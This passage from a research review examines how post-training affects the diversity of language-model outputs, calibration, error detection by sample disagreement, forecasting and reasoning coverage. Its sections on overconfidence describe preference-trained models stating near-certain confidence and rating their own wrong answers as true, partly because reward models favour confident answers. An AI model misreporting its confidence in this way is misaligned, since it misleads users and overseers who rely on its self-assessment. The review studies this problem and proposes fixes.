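| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2 / 68.4 / 35.3 | 25.4 / 58.4 / 55.9 | 22.6 / 57.2 / 55.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.1 / 55.1 / 32.8 | 25.4 / 48.0 / 27.9 | 22.6 / 46.9 / 24.9 |

The finished models were always less emotional than their base models, but only Olmo ended far below the human writers. The other three came within about two points of the *New Yorker* level and stayed above the human level on the amateur stories. This matters for the paper's main argument. Li and colleagues reject the idea that post-training simply tones down an overwrought draft, as a good editor would, partly because Olmo falls below the human level. The other families fall only slightly below it or not at all.

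Li and colleagues suggest that the base model wrote so much conflict because the web contains many emotional genres. But when it continued stories from the other two collections, it wrote about as much conflict as the human writers, so the cause is more likely something specific to the *New Yorker* continuations, such as garbled text. The classifier also matched GPT-5.5's labels on just 66% of test sentences. Li and colleagues argue that its errors can only shrink the gap between human and model text, but this assumes it makes the same kinds of error on both.

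Style variance across stories had even more exceptions, falling from base to instruct model in five of the nine comparisons with other families and rising in four. Gemma's fell in all three collections, for example from 0.47 to 0.09 times the human level on *New Yorker* stories, while Llama's rose in all three, for example from 0.75 to 1.35 times the human level on the workshop stories. Training also made Olmo's style less like the *New Yorker* writers' but more like the workshop writers'. Like the emotion scores, thematic unevenness fell in all nine comparisons, although Gemma's fell by just 0.001 in two.

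No readers judged these continuations, so the study doesn't show whether people would find the flatter ones worse. A measure of evenness may also miss features that readers notice, such as plot. *Storyscope* (2026), which Li and colleagues cite, reports that AI stories over-explain their themes and favour tidy plots with a single line of action. They also cite *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), which traces the names, settings and professions that keep recurring in AI stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. If that holds up, it is more direct evidence that preference training is responsible than any comparison of base and finished models.

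### The same ideas from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching to another model when one keeps repeating itself helps less than one would expect. They tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 open-ended prompts taken from real conversations with GPT-4. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same prompt had an average embedding similarity above 0.8.

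Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarity ranging from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a range of phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote word-for-word identical mottos for a self-help page.

Jiang and colleagues did not compare models before and after any training stage, so their study can't show that RLHF caused this. They list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination as possible causes. Models that learned from the same websites, or from each other's output, could produce similar outputs without any preference training.

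Their best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the answers from 25 models, they saw two main groups, one that compared time to a river and one that compared it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They point out that the map leaves out most of the variation between answers. A language model then sorted the 750 new answers by what they compared time to. It found a river in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer images. (Some answers contained several metaphors.)

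The correction is right, but the answers still show little variety. Among the 617 answers that gave just one metaphor, 85.1% chose the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, less than the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give. If thirty pupils each asked one of these models at random for a metaphor about time, about 24 would get a river. Time was an unusually narrow topic, though. Within single models, it had the least diverse answers of the twelve topics tested, which also included love, food and the internet.

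Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection concerns the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues compared a score of 0.8 only with the scores of answers to unrelated prompts, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Two answers can therefore score 0.8 even if one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief.

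Some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues report that even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of answer pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs expressing different ideas. This comparison is rough because the 61.2% covers pairs from the same model, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models. It is also unclear whether the 61.2% is a share of answer pairs, as the text states, or of prompts with a high average score, as the accompanying chart suggests.

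For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues also picked the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. By this measure the models overlap considerably, but each still has recognisable habits.

Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a human group might favour that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them and discarded them.

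The problem seems to persist in newer commercial models. For the 15 models in the 2026 test, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt was 0.805, in line with the 2025 results. The 2026 prompts were different and asked only for metaphors, so this is not a precise comparison over time.

### Do reward models recognise equally good answers?

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs. People often disagreed about which answer was better. When β is small, the RLHF objective can narrow outputs most arbitrarily in such cases, because a good reward model would give equally good answers nearly equal scores.

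Jiang and colleagues tested six reward models and found that their scores correlated less with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality, and also when the raters disagreed. They conclude that reward models fail to treat equally good answers as equal. They may be right, but the lower correlation is weak evidence. When answers have similar human ratings, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so even an excellent reward model would correlate less with them. A more direct test would measure how much a reward model's scores vary among answers that people rate equally.

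### Ideas in one-word answers

Narrowing also appears in tasks that involve almost no writing. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested whether a model could stand in for a varied group of people. They used ten open models with 7 billion parameters, in pairs with and without preference training, and simulated individuals by changing the prompt or raising the temperature.

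In the first task, each of 150 simulated people named the colour they associated with a word, twice, for 199 words. Two answers can differ because one person is unsure or because people disagree with each other. To separate the two, Murthy and colleagues measured the perceptual distance between a person's own two answers, $\Delta E_{\text{internal}}$, and the average distance between different people's answers, $\Delta E_{\text{population}}$. For a group of $N$ people, the diversity score for a word $w$ is

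$$d_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\frac{\left|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)\right|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If everyone is equally unsure what colour "obligation" is, the two distances match and the score is near zero, so random noise alone doesn't count as diversity. The score is high if one person always chooses grey and another always chooses red. Human participants averaged 15.82, and no model came close. Preference-trained models scored about 0.5 lower than their counterparts, a small difference compared with the human score.

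In the second task, human participants and models judged which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering model used the answers to estimate the probability that a group held more than one concept of the same word. For human participants, this probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Preference training lowered the probability for models by about 8 percentage points. Unlike the human participants, the models generally did not show more variety for politicians than for animals. Murthy and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers may have targeted political topics in alignment training.

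The pattern had exceptions here too. The preference-trained Gemma model was not consistently less diverse than its counterpart, and a few models without preference training reached the human level in the similarity task.

The study has no usable comparison for human feedback. Only one of its five pairs, Llama 2 and its chat version, involved RLHF with human preferences, and the researchers excluded the base Llama from both tasks because it gave too many invalid answers. The other four preference-trained models learned from AI-generated preferences. Some pairs also differed in more than preference training. For example, Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct were trained separately from the same base model, so differences in SFT could explain part of the gap between them.

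## What happens to answers on questions of fact?

Meta's researchers found an early sign that RLHF affects factual and creative answers differently when they trained the chat version of Llama 2 in 2023. They used ten creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, and ten factual ones, such as a question about a capital city. They sampled 25 answers to each prompt at each of fifteen temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.5, and used self-BLEU to measure how much the answers overlapped. On creative prompts, raising the temperature added variety in the RLHF versions much as it did in the SFT model. On factual prompts, it had less effect with each successive RLHF version, and the model kept giving the same response.

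Meta described this as RLHF learning to adapt the temperature to the type of prompt. The temperature formula suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a moderately higher temperature hardly affects an answer once training has made it nearly certain. Suppose a model gives one city a probability of 90% and another 10%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first to 81%. If the first city starts at 99.9%, the same change lowers it only to 99%.

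Twenty prompts are a small sample, and self-BLEU measures only wording. Later studies also found that factual answers become less varied, but they did not find that creative writing keeps its variety. The finished Olmo 3 models, which did not go through RLHF in the strict sense, kept only slightly more of their variety on stories (37%) than on TruthfulQA (21% and 33%).

### Agreement is not accuracy

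Self-BLEU also doesn't measure whether a repeated answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, the largest Llama 2 model gave truthful and informative answers 50% of the time before post-training and 64% afterwards, so more than a third of its answers were still untruthful or uninformative.

Many error detectors, including those based on semantic entropy, sample several answers to the same question and flag a possible error if the answers disagree. They assume that correct answers stay the same across samples and guesses vary, so they can miss an error that the model repeats.

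Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the year of an obscure treaty. The base model answers 1847 five times, 1851 three times and 1839 twice, and the detector flags the question because the answers disagree. After post-training, the model answers 1847 all ten times, so the detector does not flag the question. If the correct year is 1851, the model's most likely answer was wrong both before and after post-training, but the detector no longer catches the error.

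### When the samples stop disagreeing

Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions to measure how often this warning is missing. All ten answers fell into a single cluster on 40% of the questions when grouped by wording, and on 79% when grouped by embeddings.

The paper scores error detectors by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the single-cluster questions, sample disagreement scored exactly 0.500, by definition, because it gives every question the same score and so can't rank them. Token entropy, which needs only one answer, scored 0.603 on the same questions, so it keeps some signal but would rank a right and a wrong answer correctly only about six times in ten.

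The results for all 790 questions are more informative, because disagreement could at least separate questions whose answers formed one cluster from those whose answers formed several. Semantic entropy still scored only 0.548 with clusters based on wording and 0.542 with clusters based on embeddings, compared with 0.599 for token entropy. A simpler sampling method, which compares one main answer with five others by embedding, scored 0.588, which was not significantly different from token entropy. Sampling therefore has some value, though none of these detectors is good. Labelling errors may partly explain the low scores, because random errors pull every detector's score towards 0.5. A small language model labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels matched the benchmark's reference answers in only 77% of 175 clear cases.

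A single cluster can also be what the user wants. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, one model said ten times that they pass harmlessly through the digestive system. When asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, it sometimes gave the popular line about the British and sometimes the historical one about the Regulars. That disagreement is a useful hint that the popular version may be wrong.

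To see whether post-training causes the agreement, Liu compared models on the first 200 questions, grouping answers by wording.

| Model | Mean clusters in ten answers | Questions with a single cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 9.26 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 3.58 | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 9.28 | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| Mistral 7B after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 8.01 | 4.0% |
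| Mistral 7B, instruct | 7.87 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 9.46 | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT (Tülu 3) | 9.02 | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT, DPO and RLVR (Tülu 3) | 9.31 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 7.27 | 5.5% |

The effect is large for Qwen3-14B and much smaller in the other families. Post-training as a whole made Qwen3-14B's answers more alike, but the comparison can't show which stage was responsible, because Qwen has not released an SFT-only version of the model. Some of the base model's nine clusters may also be the same answer in different words.

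The data do not establish that DPO, rather than SFT, is the cause. In the Zephyr line, the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is an increase from three questions to eight, and SFT and DPO each removed about 0.6 clusters per question. In the Tülu 3 line, SFT reduced the number of clusters and the later stages partly restored it. Token entropy is better evidence that DPO is responsible, since it fell from 1.175 to 1.055 nats during Zephyr's SFT and then to 0.776 during DPO. Neither line used reinforcement learning against a reward model of human preferences, so the stage results do not test RLHF in the strict sense.

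The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. The main experiment cut answers off at 40 tokens. With a limit of 200 tokens, Qwen3-14B's single-cluster rate on a subset of 50 questions fell from 32% to 8%. Classifiers that group answers only when each entails the other found a single cluster on 6% to 9% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the wording method. Mistral 7B's rate was 78% and 92% on 50 questions when measured with two embedding models, although it looks almost unaffected in the table. The comparisons of base and instruct models all rely on wording, so it is unclear how much of the 79% figure was present before post-training. Because this is a preprint by one independent researcher, the exact rates matter less than the practical advice, which is to measure how often a particular model's answers agree before relying on disagreement to find its errors.

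### Confidence before and after training

An error detector only has to rank answers. Calibration is a stricter requirement: a calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into groups by confidence and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

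Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. An ECE of 0.1 means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

The best-known early evidence is a before-and-after comparison in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. More recent open models show the same pattern. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was well calibrated on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, while several post-trained versions were significantly overconfident. On a multiple-choice test, confidence is the probability the model gives to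 its chosen letter.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses output variance to measure a model's confidence on open questions, which have no answer letters to choose from. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, the confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

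Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. Many of the instruct models were not, and these were usually overconfident. Agreement among a base model's samples is therefore a fair guide to how likely the answer is to be right, but after post-training it often overstates that likelihood.

Nakkiran and colleagues trace the difference to the training objective. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on some set of questions, but those answers are right for only 60% of the questions. It could predict its training text better by lowering the probability of those answers, so pretraining tends to close the gap. This works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. SFT uses the same kind of objective. Reinforcement learning instead maximises average reward, so the model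 should give its best guess every time.

Calibration can therefore get worse while accuracy improves. Suppose a calibrated model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on each of 100 questions, and that answer is correct on 70 of them. If the model answers each question once, it gets between 49 and 58 right on average, because it sometimes gives a wrong answer when its most common one is correct, and less often gives the correct answer when its most common one is wrong. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it gets 70 right, but its samples now agree completely, so it appears 100% confident.

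The study separates the training stages only for Mistral 7B; the other instruct models had been through several stages at once. Mistral's base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, but the paper's summary says that "RL instruction-tuning" breaks calibration, and DPO is not reinforcement learning.

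The theory also makes Liu's results harder to interpret. Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA to be an exception because its questions target common misconceptions. A base model trained on many repetitions of the same myth can be confidently wrong before any post-training. Some of the weak error detection on TruthfulQA may therefore come from the choice of questions, and running the same detectors on base models would show how much.

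The damage seems to be reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3 models, whose last training stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. Further SFT lowered the average ECE to 0.034. For trivia and school mathematics, the SFT examples were correct answers sampled from the model itself, which kept its style largely intact. Further reinforcement learning left the ECE at 0.135, and DPO gave a similar result. This reinforcement learning was not strictly RLHF, but the contrast with SFT supports the view that the objective matters more than the amount of training.

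Repeating a question word for word may also make a model look steadier than it is. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on reworded questions. The chat model was more sensitive to the wording, while the base model was already well calibrated on each paraphrase. The chat版 version went through both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The result suggests that rewording a factual question several times may reveal uncertainty that repeating it ten times would miss.

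### Reward models that prefer confident answers

If agreement among a model's answers is unreliable, a user can ask the model to state its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their probabilities. Stated confidence is separate from output variance, since a model can give ten different answers and state 90% confidence in each. Preference training can also distort stated confidence.

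Leng, Huang and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2024) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions on common sense and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared a Llama 3 8B model before and after PPO, and a Tülu 2 model before and after DPO. The SFT versions gave a wide range of ratings, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave ratings near 10.

To find out why, the researchers tested the reward models on pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. They added a made-up confidence rating to the end of each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this rating, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with a rating from 7 to 10 than to the one with a rating from 0 to 3, even for answers that the benchmark marks as worse. When the better answer had the low rating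 and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than before the ratings were added.

These ratings are artificial, and a reward model may score an answer lower for including a line such as "Confidence: 2" if it has rarely seen such lines. But Leng and colleagues also trained language models against such reward models, and those trained with standard PPO were generally more accurate but worse calibrated than the SFT models they started from. This comparison is the most direct evidence on RLHF in the strict sense because it isolates the reinforcement-learning stage, but it covers only stated confidence.

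They then corrected the reward model by training it to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On school mathematics, PPO with the corrected reward model gave Llama 3 8B an ECE 6.44 percentage points lower than standard PPO did, and accuracy 2.73 points higher. A second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

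Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence rating, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent rewards, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is set to 2. At a stated confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 in reward, and one that scores one point below average loses 0.8. Both methods improved calibration over standard PPO, which suggests that the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher causes at least part of the problem.

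Other pressures have the same effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. It also cites evidence that instruction-tuned models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Asking a model to check its own answers can therefore fail. In one of Liu's tests on TruthfulQA, a model labelled 89.7% of its own answers true, but only 41.9% were correct.

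### Forecasts

Nobody yet knows the answer to a question about the future, so the spread of a good forecaster's samples should match the uncertainty. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1, at 70 and 405 billion parameters, on 100 simulated epidemics. In each, cases grow exponentially until a public-health measure makes them fall. The models received 60 steps from the growth phase as plain numbers and continued the series ten times. A second set of 100 series grew linearly.

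The study scores forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole set of sampled values with the actual outcome $y$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 if $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecast scores worse if it is far from the outcome or spreads its probability too widely or too narrowly around it.

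At 210 steps ahead, the instruct model's error was at least ten times its base model's on 41% of the epidemics at the smaller size and 63% at the larger. The median series' error rose by only about 20% at the smaller size, but 34-fold at the larger. At 16 steps ahead, no epidemic showed a tenfold difference. On the straight-line series, post-training made no difference to the larger model's typical error and raised the smaller model's by about 20%.

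The biggest errors came from forecasts that continued the growth far past the point where it stopped. CRPS mixes errors of position with errors of spread, so the result shows that post-training made these forecasts worse, but not that it made them narrower. Merrill and colleagues add that the comparison combines RLHF with instruction tuning, safety filtering and format changes. Their main experiments asked for a set of percentiles, but this comparison had to use raw number sequences because base models don't reliably follow instructions. The instruct models were therefore run without their usual chat template, which could account for some of the increase in error.

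In one case from those main experiments, a finished model mentioned the relevant uncertainty but left it out of its numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 was forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s and wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them. Its forecast still followed the trend, and its median was roughly seven million times too high.

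## What happens to reasoning?

Most of the evidence on reasoning is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), not RLHF. Both methods train a model to maximise its average reward. RLVR gives every solution with the right final answer the same reward, even if the reasoning is clumsy or the answer is right by luck. The reward model in RLHF scores the whole text, so it can favour one correct method or style of explanation over another. RLVR therefore puts direct pressure only on the final answer, and any narrowing of methods or wording is a side effect. RLHF could directly narrow answers, methods and wording, but we can't tell by how much from RLVR results.

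Final answers, methods and wording can vary separately. Runs that count the divisors of 196 in different ways should all get nine, and two runs that use the same method can still explain it in different words.

### Counting successes over many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ at each attempt, its average over $N$ problems is

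$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-(1-p_i)^k\big)$$

A model that solves every problem one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@16 of 97%, because the chance of 16 failures in a row is $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%. A model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 60% on both. A user who reads one answer should prefer the second model, but a developer who can check 16 answers should prefer the first.

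To reduce noise, researchers usually draw $n$ answers to a problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. They then calculate the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The distribution of wrong answers can decide a majority vote, but it does not affect pass@k. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on some problem. If its wrong answers are spread over eight values at 10% each, the correct answer is the most common one and a majority vote over many samples will select it. If 60% of its answers are the same wrong value, the vote will almost always fail. Pass@16 is 97% in both cases. Answer entropy, the entropy of the distribution over final answers, distinguishes them.

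### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions that had gone through RLVR and no other post-training. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RLVR models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

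The clearest evidence comes from a single training run, in which the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. They tested it on those problems, on 821 others from the same set, and on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

| RLVR steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Other Omni-MATH problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
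|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Between steps 150 and 450, the model gained only 3 points in pass@1 on the other Omni-MATH problems and lost more than 4 in pass@256. By the end, with 256 attempts per problem, it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than the base model did.

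At step 150, however, there was hardly any loss. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, using the GRPO scores from step 150. All six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, and three of the six did on the other Omni-MATH problems. The paper's claim that base models consistently outperform trained ones at large $k$ on every benchmark is therefore too broad. Training length seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

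The KL penalty did not protect coverage. A run with β set to 0.001 had about the same pass@1 as a run without the penalty, but a much lower pass@128. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment, a larger β also came with less varied outputs, contrary to the theory. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 during training raised pass@128 a little, but the trained model still fell behind the base model.

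The problems that each model solved overlap almost completely. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the RLVR model solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model, an instruct model, solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Some of these differences may be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average has a 37% chance of not solving it at all in the next 1,024.

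A base model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On school mathematics, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the RLVR model's 25. On AIME, they found at least one for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the RLVR model's six.

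Such checks are easy to get wrong. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The question asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. It still reaches the right answer, 73. A program is much less likely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the coding results showed the same crossover.

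The paper makes the stronger claim that every reasoning path of the RLVR models already exists in the base model. Its direct evidence is that the base model assigned the RLVR model's solutions a typical or high average probability per token. This comparison covered only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions each, and an average can hide a single decisive step that the base model would almost never take.

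The crossover also appears when RLVR follows preference training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) tested Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SFT and DPO before RLVR. On a set of competition problems, the final model solved more problems than the post-DPO version with 16 attempts per problem, but fewer with 256. The paper also found that the number of independent directions in the model's internal representations rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. In Olmo 3, SFT and DPO removed most of the output variance, so a wider internal representation doesn't imply more varied answers.

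### SFT can do the same

This pattern can also occur without reinforcement learning. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, ten times over on the same 30,000 worked solutions. Pass@1 kept rising during training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell.

The fall in pass@k is possible because pass@k depends on both the average success rate and how success is spread across problems. A model with a 60% chance of solving every problem has a pass@16 of almost 100%. If the average stays at 60% but the chance on each problem becomes either 0% or 100%, pass@16 drops to 60%. Longer SFT raised the average success rate but also moved success rates on individual problems towards 0% or 100%.

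The researchers sampled 100 Gemma solutions to each GSM8K test problem to see what had narrowed. They counted the different final answers and the different sequences of arithmetic operations, and used an embedding model to compare the solutions with each other. All three kinds of diversity declined during training, so the model was converging on one way of solving each problem, including problems it got wrong.

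The effect was milder in a larger model with broader data. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 114,000 solutions by DeepSeek R1 and tested it on AIME 2024, pass@16 and pass@32 did not fall, but their growth slowed early. The smaller model's ten passes over a narrow set of problems may have been an unusually harsh test.

Averaging the weights of an early and a late SFT checkpoint almost completely restored pass@k without further training, and also raised single-attempt accuracy (pass@1). Raising the temperature recovered some variety but lowered single-attempt accuracy. Higher accuracy therefore did not require a loss of variety, at least in these small models.

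### Answers, methods and wording under RLVR

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, measured answer entropy in two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, before and after RLVR on the MATH training problems. They sampled 256 responses to each problem and grouped those with the same final answer. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on problems that the starting models had almost never solved. Lower entropy usually means that the model has become reliably right on an easy problem, but on a hard one it often means that the model now repeats a wrong answer.

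Kim and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves performance on easier problems to the detriment of the hardest. The improvement is clear on training problems that the smaller model had solved in 65 to 128 of its 256 attempts, where the success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points. The evidence of harm is weaker. Of the 18 test problems that the model had solved one to four times, eleven stayed in that range, four improved and three dropped to zero. Some of those three drops could be due to chance, and on training problems in the same range, the average success rate rose by 0.6 points.

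RLVR also narrows the range of methods and wording in a model's solutions. For *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B with two RLVR algorithms and sampled 32 solutions to each of 300 training problems. The solutions became steadily less diverse in wording, meaning and logic over 200 training steps. Among three-token sequences that appeared in at least half of the solutions to a problem, algebraic steps increased much faster than stock phrases or restatements of the question. Part of that increase is probably harmless, because correct solutions to the same problem often need the same equations, and accuracy normally rises during RLVR.

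For most training problems, the model's answers fell into two to four groups of similarly structured solutions. The narrowing was stronger on these problems than on unfamiliar ones. The solutions formed at most two groups for 45% of training problems, compared with 22% of unfamiliar problems, in samples of about 50 each. The Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR directly from the base model kept far more of their variety in mathematics, but their accuracy hardly improved.

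### From solved problems to unsolved ones

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that a model becomes more repetitive even on problems it has not learned to solve. For both Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, they treated an entire RLVR run as one series of attempts at the training problems and compared it with the same number of attempts by the starting model, which was not updated between attempts.

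RLVR at first solved new training problems faster than plain repeated sampling did, but it later slowed down and had solved fewer of them by the end. During training, the models also gave fewer different answers to the problems they had not yet solved.

RLVR can do worse than repeated sampling from the base model because the same parameters produce the answers to all problems. A problem on which every attempt fails gives no reward to learn from, so training on that problem alone would leave the model's answers to it unchanged. But training on problems the model can solve also narrows the range of its answers to those it can't, and it stops producing unusual answers that might have been right. Song and colleagues call this the transfer of diversity degradation.

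The evidence for it is good but not conclusive. Each model's average covers only the problems it had not yet solved, so the two sets of problems can differ, which may explain some of the gap in the number of answers. The drop in the total number of solved problems isn't affected by this.

When the researchers added a bonus for answers the model had rarely given before, the model solved more training problems, but its test scores did not improve consistently. They suspect the model was wasting effort on answers it had already found to be wrong.

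### Can training extend what a model can solve?

Kim and colleagues dispute that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent. When they fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions, its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they fine-tuned it on correct solutions from its RLVR version instead, accuracy rose to 74.2%, close to the RLVR model's 74.8%. The RLVR solutions must therefore have been better in some way that the automatic check doesn't detect. They were not noticeably longer, and they contained fewer phrases such as "wait" or "let's verify". Kim and colleagues infer that the starting model could not produce such solutions at all, but the results are equally consistent with it producing them rarely.

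Distillation from a stronger model can add abilities that the base model lacks. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. Kim and colleagues found the same with a 1.5-billion-parameter version, which solved 21 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 17. The base model solved no more problems when given 512 attempts.

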